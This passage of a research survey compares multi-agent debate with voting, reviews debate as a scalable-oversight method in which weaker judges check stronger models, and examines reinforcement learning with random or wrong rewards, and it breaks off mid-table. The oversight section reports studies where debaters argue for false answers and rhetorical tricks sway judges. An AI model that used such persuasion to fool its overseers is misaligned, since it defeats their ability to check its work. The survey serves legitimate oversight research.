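The theorem is about the average agent, though, and a debate ends in a vote. In the example, a vote among the first five answers is right 68.3% of the time. After one exchange, the average agent is still right 60% of the time, but the vote is right only 66.7% of the time, because the agents now share a belief and tend to be wrong together. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Hear Both Sides*, give a formula for this kind of loss. If any two answers have correlation $\rho$, then $N$ answers are worth only

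$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. One exchange in the example produces a correlation of 0.05, so the five answers are worth about 4.2.

On a question where the right answer starts with a 40% probability, the exchange helps slightly, raising the vote's accuracy from 31.7% to 33.3%. The theorem doesn't prove that debate can't beat a vote in expectation, although *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites it as proof.

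A bigger problem is that the update rule largely assumes the conclusion. An agent adds one count for an answer whether the argument behind it is a careful proof or a blunder, so nothing in an argument can make the right answer more persuasive. The theorem shows that if agents only count answers, exchanging answers doesn't improve the average agent. It also requires each agent's belief to match the average belief of the agents it reads, which is true when identical agents all read each other but not in general for sparse debate.

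So we need experiments to tell whether real agents behave this way. Choi and colleagues report that the agents' average accuracy stays flat over the rounds of a debate, but their figures start after the first exchange. The table adds Qwen's accuracy as a single agent, which they measured in separate runs.

| Average accuracy of one Qwen agent | Before any exchange | After one round | After five rounds |
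|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 81.4% | 54.0% | 49.4% |
| School maths | 87.1% | 77.4% | 72.9% |
| Formal logic | 49.1% | 49.4% | 40.5% |
| Medicine | 78.7% | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| Common sense | 81.5% | 82.3% | 83.4% |

The results on medicine and common sense fit the theory, but the arithmetic result doesn't. Debate lowered Qwen's average score on 100 arithmetic questions by 27 points, which is very unlikely to be due to chance, and counting answers can't explain the drop. One possible cause is that Choi and colleagues capped every answer at 512 tokens and asked for the result at the end, so an agent that spent too long discussing its peers' work would have been cut off before giving its result.

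They also tried to improve debate by biasing it towards the truth. In one variant, an agent adopts the previous round's majority answer 30% of the time, which makes debate more like a vote. This variant raised Qwen's average in two-round full debate from 73.3% to 76.3%, still slightly below the vote's 76.9%.

### When arguments carry information

Hu and colleagues (2025) have a theory in which debate can beat a vote. Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, set it out beside the martingale result. In this theory, a hidden concept, such as a way of understanding the problem, shapes each response. An agent weighs each possible concept $\theta$ by how well it fits the question $x$ and every response $z_j$ that the agent has read:

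$$\text{weight of } \theta \;\propto\; P(\theta)\, P(x \mid \theta) \prod_j P(z_j \mid \theta)$$

Suppose an agent starts out 60% sure of a wrong concept and 40% sure of the right one (the numbers are invented). It reads two sloppy solutions, each twice as likely under the wrong concept as under the right one, and one clean solution that is ten times as likely under the right concept. The odds in favour of the right concept become

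$$\frac{0.4}{0.6} \times \frac{10}{2 \times 2} \approx 1.7$$

or a probability of about 63%. A vote among the three solutions would have gone two to one the other way.

The theory requires, among other conditions, that at least one first response fit the true concept better than it fits any false concept, and that good reasoning be more convincing than bad. If each wrong solution in the example were as convincing as the right one, the odds would fall to 15 to 1 against. Yoa and colleagues conclude that the two theories describe different situations. They propose a system in which one agent answers alone and consults others only when it is unsure.

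In *When Debate Helps*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) test whether real agents can tell good arguments from bad. For each combination of two models and two benchmarks, they used 50 saved debates in which the agents had proposed at least one right and one wrong answer. They took a right and a wrong argument of equal length, removed every stated answer, and measured how each argument changed an agent's preference between the answers. In all four combinations, the agent favoured the right answer more after reading the right argument. The smallest average difference was 2.0 in log odds, or about a sevenfold difference in the odds.

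The two arguments had the same length and neither stated an answer, so the difference must come from the reasoning. Similarly, *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) reports that a peer's reasoning influences an agent more than its answer alone does. The counting rule is therefore too simple for these models.

Agents can still fail to act on a good argument. According to *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), agents that started in a correct majority ended up right more than 97% of the time, but a wrong majority discouraged agents from correcting themselves. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) found that agents kept their original choice in over 90% of comparisons on opinion questions, which have no correct answer. Telling them to be hostile made them express much more disagreement, but they still rarely changed their answers.

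Even if agents recognise good arguments, debate has to do more good than harm to beat a vote. Zhao and colleagues split its net effect into three parts: questions where a right answer lost the first vote and debate rescues it, questions where nobody was right at first and debate finds the answer, and questions where the vote was right and debate spoils it. Suppose the first vote is right on 70 of 100 questions, a minority has the right answer on 15, and nobody has it on the other 15 (again, the numbers are invented). If debate rescues 40% of the minority answers, finds 10% of the missing ones and spoils 5% of the good votes, the net gain is

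$$15 \times 0.40 + 15 \times 0.10 - 70 \times 0.05 = 4$$

questions. If it spoils 11% of the good votes instead, the gain disappears. The better the first vote, the more damage even a small rate of spoiled answers does. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) reports this pattern in practice, with debate only slightly ahead of voting on average and many wins and losses cancelling out.

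### Comparisons at equal numbers of model calls

A fair test of whether exchanging answers helps gives the vote as many responses as the debate generates. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) made this comparison soon after the debate method appeared. Debate did slightly better than a vote among the same number of agents, but clearly worse than a vote among the same number of responses. *Voting or Consensus?* (2025) later varied agents and rounds separately on one benchmark, and found that adding agents raised accuracy while adding rounds of debate lowered it.

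*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) is the broadest recent test, covering 23 open models. It compared a debate among three agents over three rounds, which takes nine calls, with a vote among nine independent answers. Averaged over maths, general knowledge and common sense, a single answer scored 80.4%, debate 84.4% and the vote 84.8%. Debate used 3.4 times as many tokens in total as the vote, mostly because agents had to reread each other's answers.

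In these debates, agents corrected wrong answers about twice as often as they abandoned right ones (7.6% of cases against 4.0%). The exchange therefore improved the average agent's accuracy, contrary to the martingale theory. But agents would usually improve by switching to the majority answer without weighing any arguments, and a vote already provides that improvement.

Nearly all of debate's benefit came from the first exchange. In a separate test of ten teams of different models, accuracy rose from 84.6% before any exchange to 87.2% after one, then stayed level through three more. The test held the number of agents fixed, so the later rounds used more calls without raising accuracy.

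Ferreira and colleagues nearly reported a worse result for debate because five of the models wrote so much that the debate filled their context window, the limit on how much text they can take in and write. These models returned empty answers, which the scoring counted as wrong. In one version of the comparison, debate trailed the vote by 1.8 points before the researchers enlarged the window and by less than 0.1 points afterwards. A similar shortage of space could explain Qwen's poor arithmetic in Choi and colleagues' debates, though they did not test this.

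Another control has agents revise their answers without seeing their peers' work. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) compared this isolated revision with debate, in which agents read their peers' work before revising. On hard school maths, isolated revision scored 61.0% and debate 58.8% with a Qwen model. With a Ministral model, isolated revision scored 48.3% and debate 20.7%, which was below that model's single-answer score of 24.7%. Isolated revision also did better for all three models on hard general-knowledge questions, using less than half the tokens. If revising alone works at least as well, improvements that come from reconsidering a question are not evidence that the exchange helps.

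Debate beat the vote in one comparison, by Zhao and colleagues, who tested four-agent debate against a 20-answer vote at a matched budget. Debate averaged 74.8% and the vote 71.6% on Qwen3 4B, and 60.1% and 58.2% on OLMo 3 7B. But one task has a large effect on the average, as arithmetic does in Choi and colleagues' results. On 60 questions about moral scenarios, Qwen3 scored 50% with debate and 30% with the vote. Without those questions, it averages 78.3% with debate and 77.5% with the vote.

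Nguyen and colleagues reran plain debate and voting on four small models, using six of the seven benchmarks from *Debate or Vote*. Debate beat voting by 2.9 points on the smallest Qwen model but trailed it by 7.1 points on the next larger one. On Llama 3.1 8B, where Choi and colleagues had found that voting did better, debate led by 0.4 points. The size and direction of the difference evidently depend on the model, the tasks and the set-up.

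### Adding diversity and confidence

If plain debate fails because the agents are similar and give every answer equal weight, changing either condition might help. Zhu and colleagues changed both. To make the starting answers more diverse, they drew ten and kept the five that differed most. With Qwen 2.5 7B, this raised the share of questions with at least one correct starting answer from 79% to 91%.

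They also used reinforcement learning to train agents to state their confidence from 0 to 10 and to consider other agents' confidence. In the theory, a more confident agent's answer then adds more counts. If wrong answers add only half a count in the earlier example, the expected belief rises from 60% to 66% in one exchange. The process is no longer a martingale, provided that confident answers are more likely to be right.

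The table shows averages over six benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Vote among five answers | 74.3% | 68.5% |
| Plain debate | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| Debate with diverse starting answers | 74.9% | 69.5% |
| The same, after training to combine answers | 74.0% | 70.0% |
| The same, after training that also rewards accurate confidence | 76.0% | 70.8% |

Comparing the last two rows gives the best evidence for the effect of confidence, because both include training and diverse starting answers. Rewarding accurate confidence added 2.0 points for Qwen and 0.9 for Llama. The full method also beat the vote on the two benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues hadn't used in training.

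However, the debate's advantage over the vote doesn't show how much the exchange between agents helped, because the vote used five answers from an untrained model, while the debate started from ten candidates, ran for several rounds and used trained agents. A vote can also give more weight to more confident answers. Having the trained agents vote this way, with as many answers as the debate used, would show whether reading each other's responses still helps them.

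*Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) adds a term to the martingale theory for an agent's private critique of what it reads. Belief in the right answer then rises on average, but the proof assumes that training makes the critique favour the truth. *Remember and Reweight* (2026) gives debating agents a memory of past experience and an estimate of confidence, and reports higher average accuracy than a nine-answer vote with the same number of calls. A vote among agents with the same memory would test how much the debate itself contributed.

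Evidence is mixed on whether diversity among agents improves debate. Zhao and colleagues made slightly different agents by adding random noise to a model's weights, then selected agents whose answers complemented each other. Over five seeds, this improved on plain debate by 1.0 to 2.0 points. But when Ferreira and colleagues gave agents different personas, average accuracy fell from 84.4% to 81.9%. Debates between different models also scored 1.0 point lower than votes among those models, so a vote was enough to benefit from their differences.

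### Verdicts

- The exchange of arguments gives multi-agent debate its advantage over a single answer: **reassigned**, to having many answers and voting. Across 23 models, a vote with the same number of calls matched debate.
- A vote is more accurate than debate: **contested**. Choi and colleagues' lead for Qwen depends on arithmetic, and other comparisons point in both directions.
- Exchanging answers leaves the average agent's accuracy unchanged: **narrowed**, to agents that only count answers. Real agents also respond to the quality of the reasoning.
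- Diversity and confidence make debate better than a vote: **narrowed**, to trained agents compared with a five-answer vote from an untrained model. The missing comparison is a confidence-weighted vote with equal training and calls.

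## Debate as a way for a weaker judge to check a stronger model

Copies of a model that debate and then vote may produce a better answer, but the vote doesn't help people check the model's work, such as a proof that nobody on the staff can follow. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a different kind of debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a judge who knows less than they do, and the judge picks the winner. Developers could then train models on the judge's decisions, even for questions that no person could have judged unaided. Methods with this aim are called scalable oversight.

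### The game

Both agents see a question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements. The judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information, and that agent wins while the other loses.

In Irving and colleagues' example, two agents debate where someone should go on holiday. One says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first agent points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when neither agent can add anything that would change the judge's mind.

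Debate depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that's false, training on the judge's decisions would reward persuasion instead of honesty.

In theory, the rebuttals let a judge settle questions too big to check directly. Suppose an agent states how many prime numbers there are below $2^{20}$ (about a million), and the judge can only test one number at a time for primality. The agent must also give the count for each half of the range. If the total is false, at least one of those counts is false too, and the opponent says which. The agent then splits that half in the same way, and so on. After 20 rounds they are arguing about a single number, which the judge can test.

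Irving and colleagues prove a general version. A judge with limited time who hears from only one agent can settle problems whose solutions are easy to check. If two agents debate perfectly for enough rounds, the same judge can settle any problem solvable with a moderate amount of memory, however long solving it takes. The original theory assumed that the honest agent could do an exponential amount of computation. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed versions of debate in which the honest agent needs far less, even against an opponent who uses an exponential amount.

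Experiments on debate combine up to five ingredients:

- Hidden evidence, which the debaters can see and the judge can't.
- An opposing voice.
- Assigned positions, where the experimenters tell each debater which answer to defend. Irving and colleagues' proposal lets the agents choose, so that nobody has to lie, but most experiments assign the answers.
- Repeated rebuttal.
- The judge's own checking of what the debaters say.

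### Evidence that only the debaters can see

Irving and colleagues first tested debate on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small network that saw only six pixels of each image. It identified the right digit 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. In the debates, two agents who could see the whole image took turns choosing the pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. The honest agent won 88.9% of these games. It won only 74.4% when the dishonest agent didn't have to name a false digit in advance, so about half of the gain depended on requiring that commitment.

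Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested debate on text in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. The debaters read a science-fiction story of about 7,000 tokens and argued for three rounds over two possible answers to a question about it. The judge never saw the story. The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which one model argues unopposed for an answer and the judge can ask it questions.

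| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Khan and colleagues gave both formats the same total number of words, so debate's advantage didn't come from giving the judge more to read. However, a model judge that could read the story scored 92.5%, so debate conveyed only part of what the story contained.

The debaters could quote the story, and software marked a quote as verified if it matched the text exactly. When Khan and colleagues removed the quotes in tests with model judges, accuracy fell in both debate and consultancy, because a debater on the wrong side could invent a version of the story. Accuracy was higher with quotes alone than with quotes and arguments together. The arguments therefore helped the wrong side more than the right one, and the judge benefited mainly from the evidence. Human judges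 also seem to have depended mainly on the evidence. In a survey, 81% of those who replied said they relied mostly on quotes, and poor quotes from the honest debater contributed to 67% of the wrong verdicts in debates.

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate on tasks with and without evidence hidden from the judge. Gemini Pro 1.5 did the debating, and four models of different strengths acted as judges. On three reading tasks where only the debaters could see the article, every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B, did better with debate than unaided. On five tasks in subjects such as maths, logic and science, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. On these tasks, debate helped GPT-3.5 a little, made no significant difference to Gemini Pro 1.0, and made Gemma 7B and Gemini Pro 1.5 worse.

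The subject matter changed along with the access to evidence, so this comparison isn't a clean ablation. But together with the test of quotes, it suggests that much of the gain in the reading tasks came from finding and passing on evidence.

### A consultant who has to be wrong half the time

Kenton and colleagues also found that debate beat consultancy on every task, but they call consultancy a weak baseline. In both their study and Khan and colleagues', the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believes the consultant scores 50%. In open consultancy, the consultant chooses its own answer, and the same judge scores whatever the consultant scores, which would be 84% on Kenton and colleagues' tasks without hidden evidence.

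They therefore compared open consultancy with open debate, in which one debater defends the answer it would choose and the other has to oppose it. Debate no longer led in overall accuracy. Open consultancy did better on the reading tasks, and on the others it did about as well with the strongest judge and better with weaker ones. But judges noticed the stronger model's wrong answers much more often in a debate than in a consultancy. They were also somewhat more likely to reject its right answers.

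Which format looks better therefore depends on how often the stronger model is right. As an invented example, suppose that when the model's answer is correct, judges are right 95% of the time after consultancy and 85% after debate, and that when it is wrong, they are right 10% of the time after consultancy and 40% after debate.

| Share of the model's answers that are correct | Judge after consultancy | Judge after debate |
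|---|---|---|
| 84% | 81% | 78% |
| 75% | 74% | 74% |
| 50% | 53% | 63% |

Each format stays the same from row to row. A judge can get high overall accuracy by trusting a model that is usually right, but oversight matters most when the model is wrong.

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) take this argument further in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*. They argue that, with current models, a judge who believes whatever the model chooses to say could score higher than one using any real method of oversight. In the usual consultancy setup, the judge hears only one side, which is wrong half the time. They also argue that if debate beats this setup, it shows little more than that hearing both sides is better.

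They propose measuring how much an agent gains by telling the truth:

$$\text{agent score difference} = \log p_{\text{true}} - \log p_{\text{false}}$$

Here $p_{\text{true}}$ is the probability that the judge gives the true answer after an agent has argued for it, and $p_{\text{false}}$ is the corresponding probability for the false answer. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their natural logs is about 0.29. The judge is often fooled, but an agent still does slightly better by arguing for the true answer.

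In a small test on 100 school maths problems, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues used a related scoring rule on which 0 means that truth and falsehood are rewarded equally and 2 is the maximum. A judge with no help scored 1.24. Debate raised the score to between 1.37 and 1.42, while consultancy lowered it to between 0.28 and 0.37. A single one-sided argument without questions scored 1.23, so they conclude that talking with the consultant made the judge easier to manipulate. But the consultants also had a different prompt, which told them that their sole goal was to convince the judge and that their arguments didn't have to be correct, so the drop might come from that instruction instead of the conversation.

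Double consultancy is another way to fix the baseline. Two models argue for opposite answers without seeing each other's arguments. The judge still hears both sides, so any advantage debate has over this baseline must come from the debaters' replies to each other. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) note in *Confirmation bias* that double consultancy was the strongest baseline Arnesen and colleagues tried when they trained models to debate.

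### A critic who may agree

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tests debate without hidden evidence or assigned positions. A proposer writes a solution, and the same model, acting as a critic, writes whether it agrees and why. Both then speak for two rounds, and a weaker judge who can see the whole problem labels the solution right or wrong. The baseline, open consultancy, uses the same solution without a critic.

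The study used 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver has to work out a rule from examples. Software could check every solution, so the researchers knew when the judge was wrong.

They scored the judge by macro-F1, because accuracy can flatter a judge who approves everything. For each label, "right" and "wrong", the F1 score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{correct uses of the label}}{\text{all uses of the label} + \text{all solutions that deserve it}}$$

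and macro-F1 is the plain average of the two scores. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are right. A judge who approves all of them is 70% accurate. That judge's F1 is $140/170 = 0.82$ for "right" but 0 for "wrong", so the macro-F1 is 0.41. Another judge approves 60 of the right solutions and 10 of the wrong ones. This judge is 80% accurate, with F1 scores of 0.86 and 0.67 and a macro-F1 of 0.76. The two judges are 10 points apart in accuracy and 35 points apart in macro-F1.

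The table shows gains in macro-F1 points. The last column compares a judge who sees the solution and the critic's first message with one who sees only the solution.

| Debater and judge | Task | Problems each solves alone | Gain from full debate | Gain from first critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 122B, Qwen3.5 35B | Code | 74%, 65% | +14.0 | +18.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63%, 13% | +14.0 | +17.7 |
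| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61%, 29% | +15.7 | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss 120B, gpt-oss 20B | Code | 68%, 59% | +1.4 | −1.6 |
| Qwen3.5 35B, Qwen3 4B | Code | 65%, 52% | −0.2 | +2.3 |

Debate clearly helped three pairings and made no measurable difference to the other two, although the experiment could have missed a gain of 3 to 5 points there. Where debate helped, judges approved fewer wrong solutions and rejected correct ones about as often as before.

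The size of the first gain depends on the judge's prompt. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and to work through an example independently. With a simpler prompt, consultancy's score rose from 0.69 to 0.77 while debate's barely moved, which cut the gain to 7.3 points. About half of the original gain therefore came from instructions that lowered the baseline's score.

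Adding a critic also uses more computation. To check whether that explained the gain, Elasky and colleagues added a second consultant on the two Qwen pairings. The second consultant made no significant difference to the larger judge and made the smaller one worse. But it wrote and defended its own solution, so the test controls for computation but doesn't show what an independent case against the first solution would add.

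### What the rebuttals contributed

Elasky and colleagues' four conditions form a factorial design that varies whether there is a critic and whether there are further speeches. These are the macro-F1 scores for the first Qwen pairing.

| | No further speeches | Further speeches |
|---|---|---|
| No critic | 0.661 | 0.692 |
| Critic | 0.846 | 0.833 |

The critic adds 18.5 points without the speeches and 14.1 with them. The speeches add 3.1 points when there's no critic and subtract 1.3 when there is one. In all three pairings where debate helped, removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, and the judge gave the same verdict with or without them in 94% to 99% of cases.

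Earlier studies found similar results. In Khan and colleagues' debates, model judges did best after one or two rounds, and a GPT-3.5 judge got worse with more rounds. Kenton and colleagues found no significant change when they cut three rounds to one, and Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues found none between two and four turns.

None of this contradicts the theory. In the prime-counting example, rebuttals help because they narrow the dispute until the judge can settle it, but a judge who can read a program and follow one objection to it may not need that. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest that their maths problems were too easy for extra rounds to matter.

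These experiments also used existing models prompted to debate, while the theory concerns models trained to win. Elasky and colleagues didn't test whether rebuttals are useful during training. Rebuttals could be useful there even if they never change a verdict, because an agent that expects a reply has a reason not to open with a claim its opponent can easily refute.

### A better critic and a judge who checks

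Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of just summarising them.

The two unsuccessful pairings failed both conditions. Their critics were about as good as their judges at classifying solutions. Reviews of the judges' written reasoning also showed that they checked solutions less often with a critic. When its verdict was correct, the gpt-oss judge had checked the solution in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic and in 16% to 31% with one. In the successful pairings, judges checked in at least 78% of cases in every format.

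The comparison has only five pairings, and both conditions fail in the same two, so it can't show whether each condition is necessary. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge the small number and note that both conditions may partly reflect the models' general capability.

They have stronger evidence for the first condition, because they changed it directly. They kept the first Qwen pairing's transcripts and replaced the judge with the 122B model that had debated. The score for consultancy rose from 0.69 to 0.81, while the score for debate stayed at about 0.84, so debate's gain over consultancy fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. A critic therefore adds less when the judge is already good at spotting mistakes. The simpler prompt is only a rough test of the second condition, because it dropped three other instructions along with the one to check the solution. Reading the same debates, the 35B judge scored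 0.847 with the simpler prompt and 0.833 with the original, a difference small enough to be chance. But that judge had checked nearly every case under the original prompt and may have kept checking without being told to, so the result doesn't show whether checking matters.

In the successful pairings, the judge's score with a critic was within 3 points of the critic's own, so a judge who copied the critic's opinion would have done about as well. Copying is useful when the critic is trying to be right, as it was here, but oversight also has to work when the critic is trying to mislead. A suitable control would use critics that argue just as fluently against correct solutions. If the judge's score didn't drop, the judge would be checking the critic's arguments rather than just accepting them.

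### People as judges

Recchia and colleagues studied human judges who know that a model is usually right. In their first study, 192 people answered difficult questions about law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban with help from a chatbot that was right on 75% of them. Half of the people first read arguments for both answers. This group scored 73% and the other group 69%, both below the chatbot's own score, and the difference between the groups wasn't significant. But when the chatbot was wrong, people who had read both sides were right more often than those who hadn't. Kenton and colleagues had found the same pattern with model judges.

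In the second study, 106 freelancers read a model's answer to each question and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half also received a list of points to check, written by the model, but it didn't improve accuracy. In both groups, research made people more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. A judge who checks the first answer they see may therefore find mainly support for it.

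Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which an oversight method beat open consultancy with human judges and a leading model. Human judges reached 88% accuracy with debate in Khan and colleagues' study, but that study didn't test open consultancy, because its consultants were assigned an answer to argue for instead of choosing one.

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether rhetoric can sway people judging a debate. They had language models argue over who was guilty in four detective stories, then rewrote one side's speeches to use a trick such as jargon, a logical fallacy or extra length. That side was right in some debates and wrong in others. Among 369 judges, the tricks moved verdicts towards the side using them by 8.6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 6. The estimates for individual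 tricks were too uncertain to establish an effect.

Liu and colleagues kept only rewrites that swayed at least one of six model judges and pushed none the other way, so an average trick would probably have a smaller effect. But training against a judge would also select for tricks that work, so this is a reasonable test of the danger. The study had no consultancy condition, so it doesn't show that people are easier to fool in a debate than elsewhere.

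The judges were also right 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues treat this as an effect of speaking order. But the order never varied within a story. The honest side went first in two of the four stories, and those two may just have been easier.

### Verdicts

- Debate helps by passing on evidence that the judge can't see: **confirmed**. Judges did worse without verified quotes, and debate's gain over an unaided judge shrank or disappeared on tasks where nothing was hidden.
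- An opposing voice helps a weaker judge who can see everything: **narrowed**, to critics who are better than the judge at classifying answers. The evidence comes from five pairings on code and puzzles.
- Debate's lead in accuracy over consultancy in Kenton and colleagues' study came from the debate: **reassigned**, to assigned positions, which made the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time. Open debate still caught more of the stronger model's mistakes.
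- Repeated rebuttal improves the judge's verdicts: **reassigned**, to the first critique, which produced the whole gain by itself. The value of rebuttals in training is untested.
- Debate works because the judge checks the critic's claims: **narrowed**, to judges who check and also have a critic better than themselves. The experiments don't separate the two, and people's own research can reinforce a wrong answer.

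## Reinforcement learning on checkable answers when the reward is wrong

Debate is for questions whose answers people can't easily check, but software can check the answers to many maths and programming problems. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model answers problems with known solutions, and a program gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Developers use RLVR mainly to improve reasoning, and it was the last training stage for Tülu 3 and OLMo 3.

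RLVR allows an unusually clean test of whether a reward's content is what changes the model. The reward is supposed to work because it carries information about which answers are right. A researcher can remove that information by deciding each reward with a coin toss, while keeping the problems, the algorithm and the amount of computation the same.

### Rewards from a coin toss

Most of these experiments use GRPO. For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with the rest of the group:

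$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If 4 of 16 answers are right, each right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training makes answers with positive values more likely and the others less likely.

A faulty checker weakens this signal. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, explain that random mistakes multiply the average signal by

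$$J = 1 - P(\text{reward} \mid \text{wrong answer}) - P(\text{no reward} \mid \text{right answer})$$

In one experiment, researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions, so $J$ was 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition maths problems, compared with 75.9% without flips. Rewarding answers by coin toss would accept half of the wrong answers and reject half of the right ones, so $J$ would be zero and the model should learn nothing.

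In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used five different rewards to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in maths that scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before this training.

| Reward | What earns a point | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The known solution | 29.1 points |
| Majority vote | The answer the untrained model gave most often in 64 tries | 27.1 |
| Wrong answer | The model's most common answer, on problems where that answer is wrong | 24.1 |
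| Random | Winning a coin toss | 21.4 |
| Format | Any answer inside a box | 13.8 |

Training with random rewards produced 74% of the gain from training with correct ones. The model improved by about the same amount whether the chance of a reward was 70%, 50%, 30% or 0.1%, but at different speeds. When the chance was zero, the model stayed the same, as expected when every answer gets the same reward.

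With random rewards, other model families improved little or got worse. OLMo 2 models improved significantly only with correct rewards. Even in the general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, the random reward didn't clearly help, though the other four rewards did.

The results also depended on the age of the questions. On the 2024 AIME, a competition exam, random rewards added 10.2 points and correct rewards added 15.3. On the 2025 exam, which came out after the model, correct rewards clearly raised the score most, and the other four reward types changed it by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Each exam has only 30 questions, so differences of a point or two mean little.

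### Existing habits and a low baseline

Before this training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code and had to predict the output. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, and the rest 28%. Random rewards raised the share with code to 95.6%. If both accuracies had stayed the same, the overall score would have risen to

$$0.956 \times 60.9\% + 0.044 \times 28\% \approx 59.5\%$$

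That is 10 points above the starting score, so by this rough estimate the extra code accounts for a little under half of the 21.4-point gain.

To test whether the code itself helped, Shao and colleagues made models begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python." Without any training, this raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score to 64.4%. It lowered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's score from 36.8% to 15.2%, so writing code helps only models that are good at it. They also withheld rewards from any answer that contained Python. The format reward then no longer helped, but the wrong-answer reward helped as much as before on MATH-500. Other habits must therefore matter too, and repeating text less often seems to be one of them.

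The starting score was also misleadingly low. The untrained model scored 68.8% when the researchers put a paragraph of "Lorem ipsum", a meaningless filler text, before each question. Training on random rewards had raised the score to only 70.8%. Not every nonsense paragraph helps, but the comparison suggests that much of the gain was possible without training.

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) similarly found that Qwen's official chat template, the standard wrapping around a user's message, lowered the untrained model's score. Much of the apparent gain from RLVR only brought the model back to its score without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several reinforcement-learning papers with official or standardised ones. They argue that a trained model should at least beat an untrained one with a good prompt.

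### How clipping could turn noise into a push

Shao and colleagues use clipping, a rule that GRPO shares with PPO, to explain how random rewards could strengthen one habit more than another. Training makes several small updates to the model on each batch of answers, and clipping stops rewarding further increases in a token's probability once it has risen by 20%.

Suppose each token's advantage is +1 or −1 at random, and an earlier update happened by chance to make two tokens slightly more likely.

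| | Common token | Rare token |
|---|---|---|
| Probability when the model wrote the answer | 0.85 | 0.02 |
| Clipping limit, 20% higher | 1.02 | 0.024 |
| Probability after the lucky update | 0.86 | 0.03 |
| Next push if the advantage is +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Next push if the advantage is −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Average push | 0 | −0.5 |

The rare token's probability has passed its limit, so clipping cancels further upward pushes but not downward ones, and on average the probability falls back. The common token can't reach its limit, because no probability exceeds 1. Clipping also pushes both tokens' probabilities back up if they fall too far. Common tokens can therefore drift upwards while rare ones can't, so the model does more of what it already tended to do.

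When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, random rewards no longer helped on average, although some runs still reached high scores. In two of their three versions of this test, they avoided clipping by making only one update per batch. That also cut the number of updates to an eighth, so these two versions don't isolate the effect of clipping. Shao and colleagues offered clipping as a conjecture in the first version of their paper, but they present it as the explanation in the revised abstract of February 2026.

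In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with the same main training settings and got nearly the opposite result. Their runs without clipping often improved, and some of those with clipping got worse. Clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens. They calculated that the unclipped part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping, and concluded that the correction is too small to matter.

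The calculation is weaker evidence than the runs. Under random rewards, the unclipped part averages out to zero, so its total grows only with the square root of the number of updates. The total of a correction that always pointed the same way would grow in proportion to the number of updates, so at a ratio of 17 it would catch up after $17^2 = 289$ updates.

Both teams found that clipping makes a model's output less varied, but they disagree about whether this raises the score. Runs differed widely in both studies, which makes either result harder to trust.

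### Questions the model had already seen

Clipping makes a model's likely answers even more likely, whether they are right or wrong. Wu and colleagues argue that Qwen's likely answers were right because its pretraining data contained the test problems. To check, they gave models the first 60% of each problem and counted how often the models completed the rest word for word.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
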